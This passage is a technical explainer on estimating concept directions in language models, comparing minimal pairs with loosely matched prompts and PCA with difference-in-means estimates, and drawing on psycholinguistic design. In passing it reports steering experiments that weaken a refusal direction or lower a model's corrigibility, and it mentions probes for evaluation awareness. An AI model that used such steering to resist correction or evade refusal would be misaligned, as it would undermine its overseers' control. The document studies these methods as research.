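# Minimal pairs and loosely matched prompts for extracting concept directions from language models

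## What a concept direction is and how contrasting prompts yield one

A concept direction is a vector inside a language model that represents something a person can name, such as happiness or refusal. Researchers use these vectors to check whether a concept is present while the model reads or writes, and to push its output towards or away from the concept. They usually find the vector by running the model on prompts that express the concept and prompts that don't, then subtracting the second set of internal states from the first. The result includes whatever differs between the two sets, so if the happy prompts are also longer than the sad ones, it reflects length as well as happiness. Some researchers therefore write minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, as far as the researchers can control. Others collect large, loosely matched sets and count on the remaining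 differences to average out.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from a token's vector and the vectors of the tokens before it, then adds the update to that token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's total into probabilities for the next token.

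An activation is the value of the running total for one token at one layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) uses Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, as do several earlier researchers. This model has 32 layers, and each of its activations is a list of 4,096 numbers. A sentence of four tokens therefore produces 128 activations, and anyone extracting a direction has to choose which to use.

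The layers matter because the initial lookup ignores context. In Braun's example, "Not too bad actually", the model starts from the same vector for "bad" as it would in a complaint. Only the later updates can change that vector to reflect that the speaker is doing fine.

### Concepts as directions

The idea that a concept might correspond to a direction comes from older work on word vectors. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so about the same offset separates the male and female words in both pairs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces how this observation grew into a general claim about neural networks. The strong version of the claim, that every concept a network uses is a direction, is false because some language models place the days of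 the week on a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is that some concepts are directions. The survey's supporting cases include sentiment in film reviews, which makes a happy/sad direction more plausible.

In one of their examples, researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from an activation, on a small model that had learned the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached 62 to 75% accuracy. Probes for whether the stone was *mine* or *yours*, from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99%. The model had learned the second distinction rather than the first, so a prompt designer could not have fixed the black/white contrast by matching prompts more carefully.

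For most concepts the standard estimate is the difference in means. Write $a(x)$ for the activation that the model produces on prompt $x$, at some fixed layer and token position. With $n_+$ positive prompts and $n_-$ negative ones,

$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} a(x_i^+) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} a(x_j^-).$$

When the prompts come in pairs, $v$ is also the average of the differences within pairs, so shuffling the partners would not change it. Matching affects $v$ through the prompts the designer chooses, which influence the bias and variance of the estimate.

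### Reading and steering

To detect the concept in new text, one projects an activation onto the direction,

$$s(a) = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

and treats a larger $s$ as more of the concept. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did this token by token with a direction for refusal. In a reply to someone who wanted to break into a friend's Instagram account, the words "I cannot help" lay on the positive side and the words describing the break-in lay on the negative side.

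Steering uses the same vector the other way round. While the model generates text, one replaces the activation $a$ with

$$a' = a + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ should make the output happier and a negative one sadder. Too large a value in either direction degrades the text.

A probe gives a second way to detect a concept. Its weights $w$ also form a list of 4,096 numbers, and it scores an activation $a$ by $w \cdot a + b$, where $b$ is a constant. The weights can differ from $v$ because they are chosen to tell the two sets of prompts apart, while $v$ is the difference between the sets' mean activations. Suppose activations had two coordinates, happy prompts exceeded sad ones by 1 on both on average, and the second coordinate also varied widely for unrelated reasons. The difference in means would be $(1, 1)$, but a good probe would put most of its weight on the first coordinate, since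 the second is a poor guide to the label. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the general point that $v$ is a displacement between activations and $w$ is a rule for reading them, so the two transform differently under a change of coordinates.

Their argument also bears on cosine similarity, the usual measure of whether two directions agree:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

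The cosine runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for the same direction. It depends on the scale of the axes. The vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular, but stretching the first axis threefold turns them into $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, whose cosine is 0.8. This is a problem in some parts of a model. For example, the query and key vectors of the attention mechanism can absorb such a stretch without changing what the model computes, so angles there carry no information about the model. The residual stream does not have this freedom, so cosines between its directions can be used, though this still assumes that the model's own axes are the right ones.

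A small cosine between two concept directions is weak evidence that steering along one will leave the other concept alone. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes an ideal case in which concepts that don't interfere logically have perpendicular directions, and steering along one doesn't affect the others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested how closely real models match this ideal. They built difference-in-means directions for 67 behaviours, kept those that changed their own behaviour (about 50 in each of three models), and scored the effect of each on the other behaviours. Between 33 and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, against about 0.007 for random directions. Cosine similarity alone explained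 at most 19% of the variation in side effects. Its accuracy is limited because cosine is symmetric and the effects often aren't. In one model, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

Some of these side effects come from confounds, which are properties that happened to differ between the two sets of prompts. Prompt design can address only these. Other side effects come from the concept itself, or from how the model handles it later in its computation. For example, a model that becomes more thorough will probably also explain more, even if the direction has no confounds.

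### From one pair to hundreds

Before 2023, finding a steering vector generally required training. One method ran a separate classifier for each attribute, and another searched for each vector by gradient descent. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which needs no training. The method runs the model once on each of two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts the second prompt's activations from the first's at one layer. It then adds a multiple of the result while the model continues some other text. With the love vector added, GPT-2 XL continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. Adding a vector from "weddings" minus a blank prompt at the best layer raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

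People were surprised that two prompts were enough to change the output, but a single pair doesn't show what the vector contains. "Love" and "Hate" differ in spelling and in the words that tend to follow them, as well as in sentiment, and with only one pair these other differences don't average out. The blank prompt is an even worse control, because "weddings" minus a blank contains every difference between a word and no word. Panickssery and colleagues later noted that the method did not work consistently across behaviours and was not robust to changes of prompt.

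Next came Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, who used several prompts, typically between 5 and 128, and replaced subtraction of means with principal component analysis. They took the differences $d_i$ between paired activations and looked for the line along which those differences spread the most. Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2025), in *Dialz*, a software toolkit that offers both methods, write this as the unit vector $w$ that maximises

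$$\sum_i (d_i \cdot w)^2.$$

Squaring the differences makes principal components depend more on good matching than a difference in means does. Suppose the two texts in each pair differ a lot in length, with the happy text longer in half the pairs and the sad text longer in the other half. In a difference in means, the positive and negative length differences cancel. Once squared, they are all positive and add up, and if they are large enough the first component will be a length direction. Zou and colleagues likewise found in practice that pairing worked better when the two texts were alike in everything except the target concept. Squaring also discards the sign, so somebody has to check afterwards which end of the direction is the happy one. The choice of method seems to matter less on well-matched data. Panickssery and colleagues cite earlier work on sentiment in which the two methods gave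 similar vectors.

Panickssery and colleagues (cited in many later papers as Rimsky et al.) returned to the difference in means and used more pairs. Their method, contrastive activation addition, averages over 290 to 1,000 pairs per behaviour. They tried it on seven behaviours in Llama 2 chat models, with uneven results. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it.

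They used many diverse pairs to reduce noise in the vector, and to cancel confounds, they held everything fixed except the answer. Either can be done without the other, since a dataset could contain hundreds of diverse prompts with no matching or only a handful of perfectly matched pairs.

### A scale from minimal to loose

Minimal pairs and loosely matched prompts are best thought of as the two ends of a scale. Here are four designs for a happy/sad direction, from the tightest to the loosest:

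| Design | Positive | Negative | What differs besides the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word in a template | a teacher is happy | a teacher is sad | the identity of the last word |
| Answer letter | "Are you feeling happy today?" with options (A) Yes and (B) No, then "(A" | the same text, then "(B" | the letter |
| Opposed system prompts | a question after an instruction to be extremely happy | the same question after an instruction to be extremely sad | the wording of the instruction, and the reply if the model writes one |
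| Two collections of text | cheerful holiday reviews | letters of condolence | topic, length, vocabulary, author and more |

The teacher pair comes from Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*. They had a language model list 100 subjects, put each into the template "a {subject} is {pole}", and read the activation at the last token, where the word "happy" or "sad" appears. They worked with models that generate both text and images, and the vector from these sentences also made the generated images happier or sadder, which suggests that it represents more than two English words.

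Contrastive activation addition uses answer-letter pairs. For example, one of its corrigibility questions asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. Option A consents, option B refuses, and the two prompts are identical except that one ends in "(A" and the other in "(B". The letter itself has no connection to consent. It only points to one of the options, which both prompts include in full. The difference between the two activations can therefore carry the behaviour only if the model has linked the letter to the meaning of its option at that token.

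The model does seem to represent the option the letter stands for, starting partway through its layers. When Panickssery and colleagues let the model continue after the letter, it typically produced a justification for the option it had been given. They also plotted the activations on two axes. The activations always clustered by letter, but they separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model, this separation was visible at layer 10 but not at layer 9. So the prompts in a pair can differ minimally in text but only indirectly in meaning, and the letter remains a possible confound.

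Opposed system prompts can give closely or loosely matched pairs, depending on which tokens the researcher takes activations from. Siddique and colleagues' toolkit uses an instruction such as "Act as if you are extremely filled with love", or the same instruction with "hate", and follows both versions with the same few hundred sentence openings. The final token is then the same in both prompts, and only the instruction before it differs. If the researcher instead averages activations over replies the model writes itself, the two texts can differ in length, subject and style, and the pairs are then only loosely matched.

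In some experiments, Zou and colleagues used unlabeled texts without matching them at all, and took differences between the activations for one text and another. The method depended on a template around each text, which asked the model to consider how much of the concept the text contained and ended just before the answer. When the concept was happiness, for example, the template made happiness relevant even if the text itself did not bring it up.

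Loosely matched prompts are also useful for concepts that have no natural opposite, where even carefully written minimal pairs fall short. Happy and sad are easy to pair because they are opposites that fit the same place in a sentence. Lee and colleagues point out that matched pairs do not extend naturally to every concept, and give the example of a direction that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. The minimal partner of a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge might mention another bridge, another sight in San Francisco or no landmark at all, and each choice would yield a different direction. Even happiness requires a choice of contrast, since "a teacher is calm" would match "a teacher is happy" as closely as "a teacher is sad" does.

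A researcher limited to a few hundred prompts could use near-identical sentences from one template, questions with lettered answers, or varied text that nobody has matched by hand. Which design, with the same number of prompts, gives a direction that represents the concept and little else?

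## What pairing changes in the estimate

Shuffling the partners leaves the difference in means unchanged, as the previous section mentioned, because with $n$ pairs

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a(x_i^+) - a(x_i^-)\right) \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(x_i^+) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(x_i^-).$$

Shuffling the sad prompts changes the individual differences on the left, but the right-hand side still contains the same activations with the same signs.

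Suppose activations had only two coordinates, one for happiness and one for the profession of the person in the sentence. A happy teacher is at (1, 3), a sad teacher at (0, 3), a happy soldier at (1, −3) and a sad soldier at (0, −3). Subtracting sad from happy within each profession gives (1, 0) twice. Pairing each happy person with the sad person of the other profession gives (1, 6) and (1, −6). Both pairings average to (1, 0).

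The difference in means doesn't need pairs. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) defines it for sets of unequal size, which can't be fully paired. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, used the same formula for unpaired and paired data. For sentiment, they took the difference between the averages of unpaired positive and negative sentences, and for truthfulness, they compared correct and incorrect answers to the same questions.

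Minimal pairs improve a difference in means only by changing which texts are in each set. If each sentence such as "a teacher is happy" is paired with one such as "a teacher is sad", with the same subject, both sets contain the same subjects in the same proportions. A researcher who used one list of subjects for both sets without recording the pairs would get the same vector.

If the pairs are recorded, one can also compare their differences with each other. In the example above, the two differences are identical when the professions match and have a cosine similarity of −0.95 when they don't.

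### Bias and noise

To see how the contents of the sets affect the estimate, write an activation as a sum of parts:

$$a = b + y\,c + \sum_k z_k u_k + \varepsilon.$$

Here $b$ is a base that all prompts share and $c$ is the effect of the concept, with $y = 1$ for positive prompts and $y = 0$ for negative ones. Each $u_k$ is the effect of another property, such as topic or length, and $z_k$ is the amount of that property in the prompt. The noise $\varepsilon$ is everything else and averages to zero.

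Subtracting the two means gives

$$v = c \;+\; \sum_k \left(\bar z_k^{\,+} - \bar z_k^{\,-}\right) u_k \;+\; \left(\bar\varepsilon^{\,+} - \bar\varepsilon^{\,-}\right).$$

The base cancels, leaving the concept effect, each confound's effect multiplied by its imbalance between the sets, and noise.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, analyse a similar model, with an intended concept, an unwanted concept and noise. They need the unwanted concept's direction so they can train models not to rely on it. They show that the difference in means recovers this direction, up to scale, if the unwanted concept varies independently of the intended concept and the noise in the data used for the estimate. A balanced set of contrasting examples can satisfy this condition even if the training data mixes the two concepts completely.

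Unbalanced sets add a bias to the estimate, and collecting more of the same data doesn't remove this part of the error. Suppose 70% of the happy texts are about holidays, but only 30% of the sad ones. The imbalance is 0.4, so $v$ contains 0.4 times the holiday effect. Ten times as many texts from the same sources would still be 70% and 30% about holidays.

Chance imbalances shrink as samples grow. If half the texts in both sources are about holidays, the share of holiday texts will typically differ by about 7 percentage points between two random samples of 100, and by about 0.7 between two samples of 10,000. Loosely matched designs rely on this averaging, but it reduces only the differences caused by random sampling.

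The noise shrinks in the same way. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of $\varepsilon$. Its trace, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$, is the sum of the noise variances over all coordinates, which equals the average squared length of the noise in one activation. Averaging $n$ independent activations divides this trace by $n$. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) proves the corresponding result for a fixed set of concept examples compared with $N$ random ones, where the total variance of the difference in means is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/N$. Its experiments on images, tables, text and combined image-text models showed roughly this $1/N$ decline.

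This variance accounts only for the sampling of the random examples. If the concept set is 50 fixed texts, any peculiarity of those 50 stays in the vector however large $N$ becomes, so a stable vector can still be wrong. When both sets are random and independent, with $n$ prompts each, the variances of their means add up to $2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/n$.

Minimal pairs are not independent in this way. "A teacher is happy" and "a teacher is sad" share a subject, a template and a length, so part of their noise is the same and cancels in the subtraction. Let $r$ be the correlation between the noise of two partners, which here means their total covariance divided by $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$. The noise variance of $v$ is then

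$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) - 2r\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{n} \;=\; \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)(1-r)}{n}.$$

With $r = 0.9$, ten minimal pairs give as precise an estimate as a hundred pairs of independent prompts. Matching does not reduce the noise when $r = 0$, and it increases the noise when $r$ is negative.

This is a general property of paired comparisons. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) derives the same reduction in variance for an economic simulation run under two policies with the same random seed. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) derives it for differences between human evaluation scores, and also finds that the unpaired design has a larger estimated variance in practice.

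The correlation $r$ still reduces the noise in the difference in means after the partners are shuffled, because each happy sentence's original partner is still in the sad set and their shared noise cancels. But shuffled partners have different subjects, so their noise is no longer correlated. A researcher who estimated the noise from the scatter of the shuffled differences would get about $2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/n$, which is ten times too large when $r = 0.9$.

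One can estimate $r$ from the true pairs. Dividing the total variance of the differences by the sum of the total variances of the two sets gives $1 - r$.

### A worked comparison

Suppose the concept effect has length 1 and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) = 25$, so the noise in one activation is typically about five times as long as the effect we are looking for. If the bias and the noise are both perpendicular to the concept, the cosine between the estimate and the true direction is approximately

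$$\cos(v, c) \approx \frac{\lVert c \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert c \rVert^2 + \lVert \text{bias} \rVert^2 + \text{noise variance}}}.$$

The assumption about noise is reasonable if the noise is spread over many of the model's thousands of coordinates, because little of it will then lie along the concept direction. If a few directions hold most of the noise, the cosine will vary more from sample to sample.

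Suppose that in the loose sets, exactly 70% of the happy texts and 30% of the sad ones share a topic whose effect has length 2 and is perpendicular to the concept. The bias is then 2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.8. With 100 loose pairs, the noise variance is 2 × 25/100 = 0.5, so the cosine is $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.64 + 0.5} = 0.68$. With infinitely many pairs, the noise term disappears and the cosine is $1/\sqrt{1.64} = 0.78$.

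For minimal pairs with $r = 0.9$ and no bias, ten pairs also have a noise variance of 0.5, but the cosine is $1/\sqrt{1.5} = 0.82$. A hundred pairs give 0.98. In this example, ten minimal pairs give a higher cosine than any number of loose ones.

This comparison favors the minimal pairs because it leaves out a bias they can have. In the teacher template, every pair swaps "happy" for "sad". Any difference between those words besides mood, such as how common they are, affects every pair in the same way and doesn't average out. Suppose this shared bias has length 1 and is also perpendicular to the concept. The table compares this case with the earlier ones and adds loose sets in which the topic makes up exactly half of each side.

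| Design | 10 pairs | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose, topic split 70/30 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Loose, topic split 50/50 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Minimal, no shared bias | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Minimal, shared bias of length 1 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The biased minimal pairs are much better than either loose design at 10 pairs and worse than both at 1,000. When the minimal pairs have the larger bias, the ranking reverses at

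$$n^* = \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\, r}{\lVert \text{bias}_{\text{minimal}} \rVert^2 - \lVert \text{bias}_{\text{loose}} \rVert^2}.$$

The 70/30 sets overtake minimal pairs at 45/(1 − 0.64) = 125 pairs, and the balanced sets overtake them at 45. If the shared bias were shorter than 0.8, minimal pairs would be more accurate than the 70/30 sets at every size. Perfectly balanced loose sets would eventually overtake minimal pairs with any nonzero shared bias, though for a bias of 0.3 this would take 500 pairs.

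I chose these lengths for illustration, and a different concept or layer would move the crossing point.

A researcher who can collect 1,000 loose prompts per side with the resources needed for 100 biased minimal pairs would also be comparing 0.77 with 0.70, rather than two designs of equal size.

### What agreement between pairs can reveal

Directional agreement measures how closely the differences from individual pairs point the same way. Braun calculated it as the average cosine similarity between each difference and the resulting vector, and found that behaviours with higher agreement were easier to steer reliably. Calculating it requires real pairs, since shuffling which prompts are paired changes the differences.

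In the worked example, the difference from a single unbiased minimal pair has a cosine of about 0.41 with the long-run average of such differences. For loose prompts paired at random, the cosine is about 0.18. A low cosine is therefore a sign that the estimate will need many pairs.

A confound present in every pair can raise the agreement between pairs while making the estimate less accurate. Adding the shared bias of length 1 to the minimal pairs raises their agreement from 0.41 to 0.53, because every difference now has another component in common. It also lowers the cosine between the 100-pair estimate and the true concept from 0.98 to 0.70.

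The same problem affects the signal-to-noise ratio that Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, recommend as a diagnostic:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^-)},$$

where $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ are the covariance matrices of the activations in the two sets. Across 38 multiple-choice datasets and six models, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, meaning how strongly the model's preference for the target answer responded to the steering strength. They also built synthetic activations with a known concept direction. There, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions, and directional agreement did almost as well, at 0.90.

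The synthetic result applies to noise but not bias, because the interfering features had the same distribution in both sets. A systematic confound makes $v$ longer, which tends to raise the ratio. In the worked example, the 70/30 topic split raises the ratio from about 0.02 to about 0.03 while making the direction worse. The ratio also doesn't account for the correlation between paired prompts, so it understates the precision of the estimate for minimal pairs with $r = 0.9$.

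### Means and principal components

The first principal component of the differences needs better matching than the mean does, as the previous section explained, and it can also miss the shift between the two sets altogether. Im and Li (2025) illustrate this in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* with an ideal case, in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector $v^*$. The mean of the differences is then exactly $v^*$, but the first principal component is undefined, because it is the direction in which the differences vary most and these differences don't vary.

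In real data the differences always vary somewhat, but this variation may have nothing to do with the concept. Let $\delta$ be the average difference and $C$ the covariance matrix of the differences. Standard principal component analysis subtracts $\delta$ from every difference before looking for the direction of greatest variance, so it uses only $C$ and discards the shift the researcher wanted to find between the sets.

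Some methods preserve the shift $\delta$. The version in the previous section maximises the sum of squared projections without subtracting the average, which amounts to using $C + \delta\delta^\top$. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 at random, so the average is close to zero and the shift appears as a spread between $\delta$ and $-\delta$. *EasySteer* (2025), a steering toolkit, has an option that subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members, which leaves plus and minus half of each difference and so also preserves the shift.

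Even then, if the other variation is perpendicular to the shift, the first component follows the shift only when $\lVert \delta \rVert^2$ exceeds the variance in every other single direction. In the worked example, the squared shift is 1 and the differences within unbiased minimal pairs have a total noise variance of 5. If one direction had more than a fifth of that noise variance, the first component would follow that direction instead. For independent loose pairs, whose differences have a total noise variance of 50, more than 2% would be enough.

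The topic also distorts the first component, and more than it distorts the difference in means. With the 70/30 split, random pairing and unlimited data, the first component would have a cosine of 0.43 with the concept, compared with 0.78 for the difference in means. This assumes that the remaining noise spreads evenly over all directions. With a 50/50 split the gap is larger, because the difference in means recovers the concept exactly while the first component becomes a pure topic direction, like the length direction in the previous section.

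*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found a nuisance of this kind in Google's Gemma 2 2B. At the model's earliest layer, the first principal component of the activations for a set of words mainly represented word length. This hid the regular offset between countries and their capitals, partly because "Switzerland" is much longer than the other words in the example.

Im and Li compared the methods on seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using answer-letter pairs and the same layer for all methods. For all seven behaviours, adding the difference in means gave a higher average probability of the target answer than adding the first component. For refusal, this probability was 88% when the difference in means was added and 23% when it was subtracted. With the first component, the probabilities were 64% and 63%, so reversing the vector had almost no effect.

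The pairs were closely matched, so loose prompts can't explain the failure. The answer letters are a plausible cause. Even when the letters are balanced, their effect cancels only in the mean, and they remain a large source of variation that principal component analysis can capture.

Im and Li also prove that the difference in means minimises the average squared distance

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a^+ - a^- - v \rVert^2$$

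between a positive activation and its negative partner after steering. The proof takes one step, since setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives $v = \mathbb{E}(a^+ - a^-)$. This makes the mean the best single shift from one set to the other, but the best shift includes any confound that separates the sets.

Other evidence also favours the mean over the principal component. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that principal component analysis did worse than most baselines in recent tests of steering and concept detection. But changing the estimator doesn't correct biased data. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), whether the model was right on a logic task coincided almost perfectly with which label it gave, so a vector built from its right and wrong answers mostly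 captured a preference for one label. Switching from the difference in means to the first principal component led to the same problem.

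## Writing minimal pairs by psycholinguistic rules

No estimator can remove a bias that every pair shares, so the researcher has to deal with it while writing the prompts. Psycholinguists have worked on this problem for decades. They study how people process language by changing one property of a sentence and measuring reading time or brain activity, and any other change to the sentence can produce a false result. Most of their rules for avoiding this also apply to language models, where researchers measure activations instead.

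### Items, conditions and word matching

A psycholinguistic experiment consists of items, each a set of matched sentences called conditions. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) takes its materials from SyntaxGym, a collection of grammar tests with this layout. One item contains "The author near the senators is good" and "The authors near the senator are good", plus an ungrammatical version of each with the wrong verb. The noun next to the verb always has the opposite number from the subject, so a model can't pass by agreeing with the nearest noun. Every item in a test has the same sequence of regions (here the subject, the preposition, the second noun and the verb), so researchers can compare them across items.

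In the happy/sad template from the first section, "a teacher is happy" and "a teacher is sad" form one item with two conditions.

People take longer to read long words and rare words, so psycholinguists match the words they compare for length and for frequency in a large body of text. For activations, the relevant length is the number of tokens. An extra token shifts everything after it by one position, so the two prompts' final activations differ in position as well as meaning. Zeng and colleagues have this problem with distance, one of their eight concepts, because they pair "a flower is far away" with "a flower is nearby".

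Frequency is harder to match for happy and sad, since "happy" is several times as common as "sad" in English, and adding subjects to the template doesn't change that. An alternative is to use several word pairs, with the happy word more common in some and the sad word more common in others. The two words in a pair can differ in frequency as long as the happy words and the sad words have the same average frequency.

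### Crossing two factors to test the subtraction

Subtracting a model's activations on sad sentences from its activations on happy ones assumes that changing the mood of a sentence doesn't affect the rest of the model's processing. Psychologists know this assumption from reaction-time research. In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders timed people responding to a signal, timed them again when they also had to choose between responses, and took the difference as the time they needed for the choice. Critics later objected that adding a choice might also change how people perceive the signal or prepare to respond, in which case the difference would include more than the time needed to choose.

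The same thing can happen within a sentence. After "At the wedding, the teacher was", the word "sad" is more surprising than "happy", so changing the mood also changes how well the word fits what came before.

A 2×2 design can detect this. It crosses mood with a second factor, here the setting, which gives each item four conditions. Suppose activations had one coordinate for mood and one for how unexpected the last word is:

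| Sentence beginning | "happy" | "sad" | Happy minus sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the wedding, the teacher was | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| At the funeral, the teacher was | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

Using only weddings would give (1, −1), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the mood direction. Averaging over both settings gives (1, 0), which is the mood direction. Any effect of the setting cancels within each row.

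The difference between the two rows is the interaction,

$$I = \big[a(\text{happy, wedding}) - a(\text{sad, wedding})\big] - \big[a(\text{happy, funeral}) - a(\text{sad, funeral})\big],$$

which is (0, −2) in this example. If the assumption behind subtraction held for this factor, $I$ would be zero. In practice noise keeps it from being exactly zero, so one averages $I$ over many items and compares the length of the average with the lengths that result from flipping the sign of each item's $I$ at random. An average much longer than the random ones means that the mood change does something different in the two settings.

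Interactions are likely in a language model, because each layer combines a word with its context in ways that are not additive. Materials that show an interaction can still be useful. In the example, the two unwanted effects are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the average. If a happy guest at a funeral were more surprising than a sad guest at a wedding, some of the surprise would remain in the vector. The test also covers only the factor that the researcher crossed, so finding no interaction with setting gives no information about word frequency. A later section describes a 2×2 test of probes for whether a model recognises that someone is evaluating it.

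### Counterbalancing and norming

People who have just read "a teacher is happy" will read "a teacher is sad" differently from people who haven't. Psycholinguists therefore divide their items over several lists, so that each participant sees every item in only one condition and each list contains every condition equally often. A language model processes each prompt separately, so researchers can give it every item in every condition. They still need to balance properties within the prompts, such as which letter marks the happy answer or which of two people comes first.

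Oba and Sugawara (2026), in *CxMP*, balanced such properties in a benchmark of what sentence patterns imply. For example, "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" implies that helping Emma is harder. For patterns with two people, they also swapped the people. They repeated the sentences with female names, male names, bare labels such as "Name B" and common nouns. A common noun can reveal the answer because, for example, "teacher" occurs with "teach" much more often than with "learn", so a model could match the words without understanding who did what.

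Norming means having people rate the materials before the experiment. Oba and Sugawara used a language model to fill in their templates, which produced about 43,000 pairs, and then asked native English speakers to choose the more plausible continuation for 896 items. Each item had three raters. The majority chose the intended answer for 96.65% of the items, and all three raters agreed on 83.59%. That is a good result for generated text, but if the whole dataset has the same error rate, most raters would reject the intended answer in about 1,400 pairs.

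For a happy/sad set, raters would judge how happy the person in each sentence seems and how natural the sentence sounds. The model's probability for "happy" after "At the funeral, the teacher was" can serve as a further norm. It measures how unexpected the word is for the model, which human ratings can only approximate.

### Items as a sample

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", his name for drawing conclusions about a whole language from results that may hold only for the words tested. Many researchers had done this. Suppose people recognise 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. Testing more people makes the result more certain for those 40 words, but not for nouns and verbs in general, because another 20 of each might behave differently.

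Clark's remedy was to require that an effect be large compared with the variation between people and also with the variation between items. If $F_1$ is the usual test statistic over people and $F_2$ the one over items, he proposed using

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2},$$

which is always smaller than either. Today most psycholinguists fit mixed-effects models, which estimate the variation between people and between items together.

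Someone extracting a direction from one language model has a single "participant", so the sampling error comes from the items, and it can arise at several levels at once. Zeng and colleagues' happy/sad sentences cover 100 subjects but only one template and one pair of mood words. When they split their pairs into random halves and extracted a vector from each, the two text vectors had a cosine of at least 0.91 for every concept. So 50 subjects are enough to get a stable vector from that template. But both halves share the template and the mood words, so a bias from either would appear in both vectors.

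Changing the words can matter much more than changing the subjects. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) describes vectors that push a model from a source word towards a target word, with five source words for each target, such as TREASURY, LENDER and BROKERAGE for BANK. For the three targets with published similarities, vectors from different sources to the same target had cosines of only about 0.3 to 0.4, and some of that similarity presumably comes from the shared target word. So a vector from one word pair can be precise and still differ a lot from the vector another reasonable pair would give. A later section covers how this affects the effective number of items.

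### From grammar tests to CausalGym

Researchers have used psycholinguistic materials with language models mainly to test grammar. In 2016 Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg tested whether recurrent neural networks could predict if a verb would be singular or plural from the words before it, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". Others then wrote pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked whether a model gave the grammatical one a higher probability. This approach became known as targeted syntactic evaluation. BLiMP, a benchmark from 2020, contains 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs. SyntaxGym, from the same year, has 33 tests, each with fewer than 50 items but with the full layout of conditions and regions.

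Ungrammatical sentences are useful for testing probabilities but bad for extracting a direction. Subtracting the activations for "The author near the senators are good" from those for the correct version would capture both the difference between "is" and "are" and the model's response to a grammatical error. That response wouldn't average out across pairs, because the ungrammatical sentence would always be the one subtracted.

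Arora and colleagues therefore kept only the two grammatical conditions of each item and cut the sentences off before the verb. The pair becomes "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", which lead the model to predict "is" and "are". In SyntaxGym the second noun changes along with the subject, but they kept it the same in both sentences, so only the number of the subject differs.

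The shared regions let them generate many pairs from a few items. They treated each region as a slot and collected the words that the original items had in that slot. To make a pair, their program:

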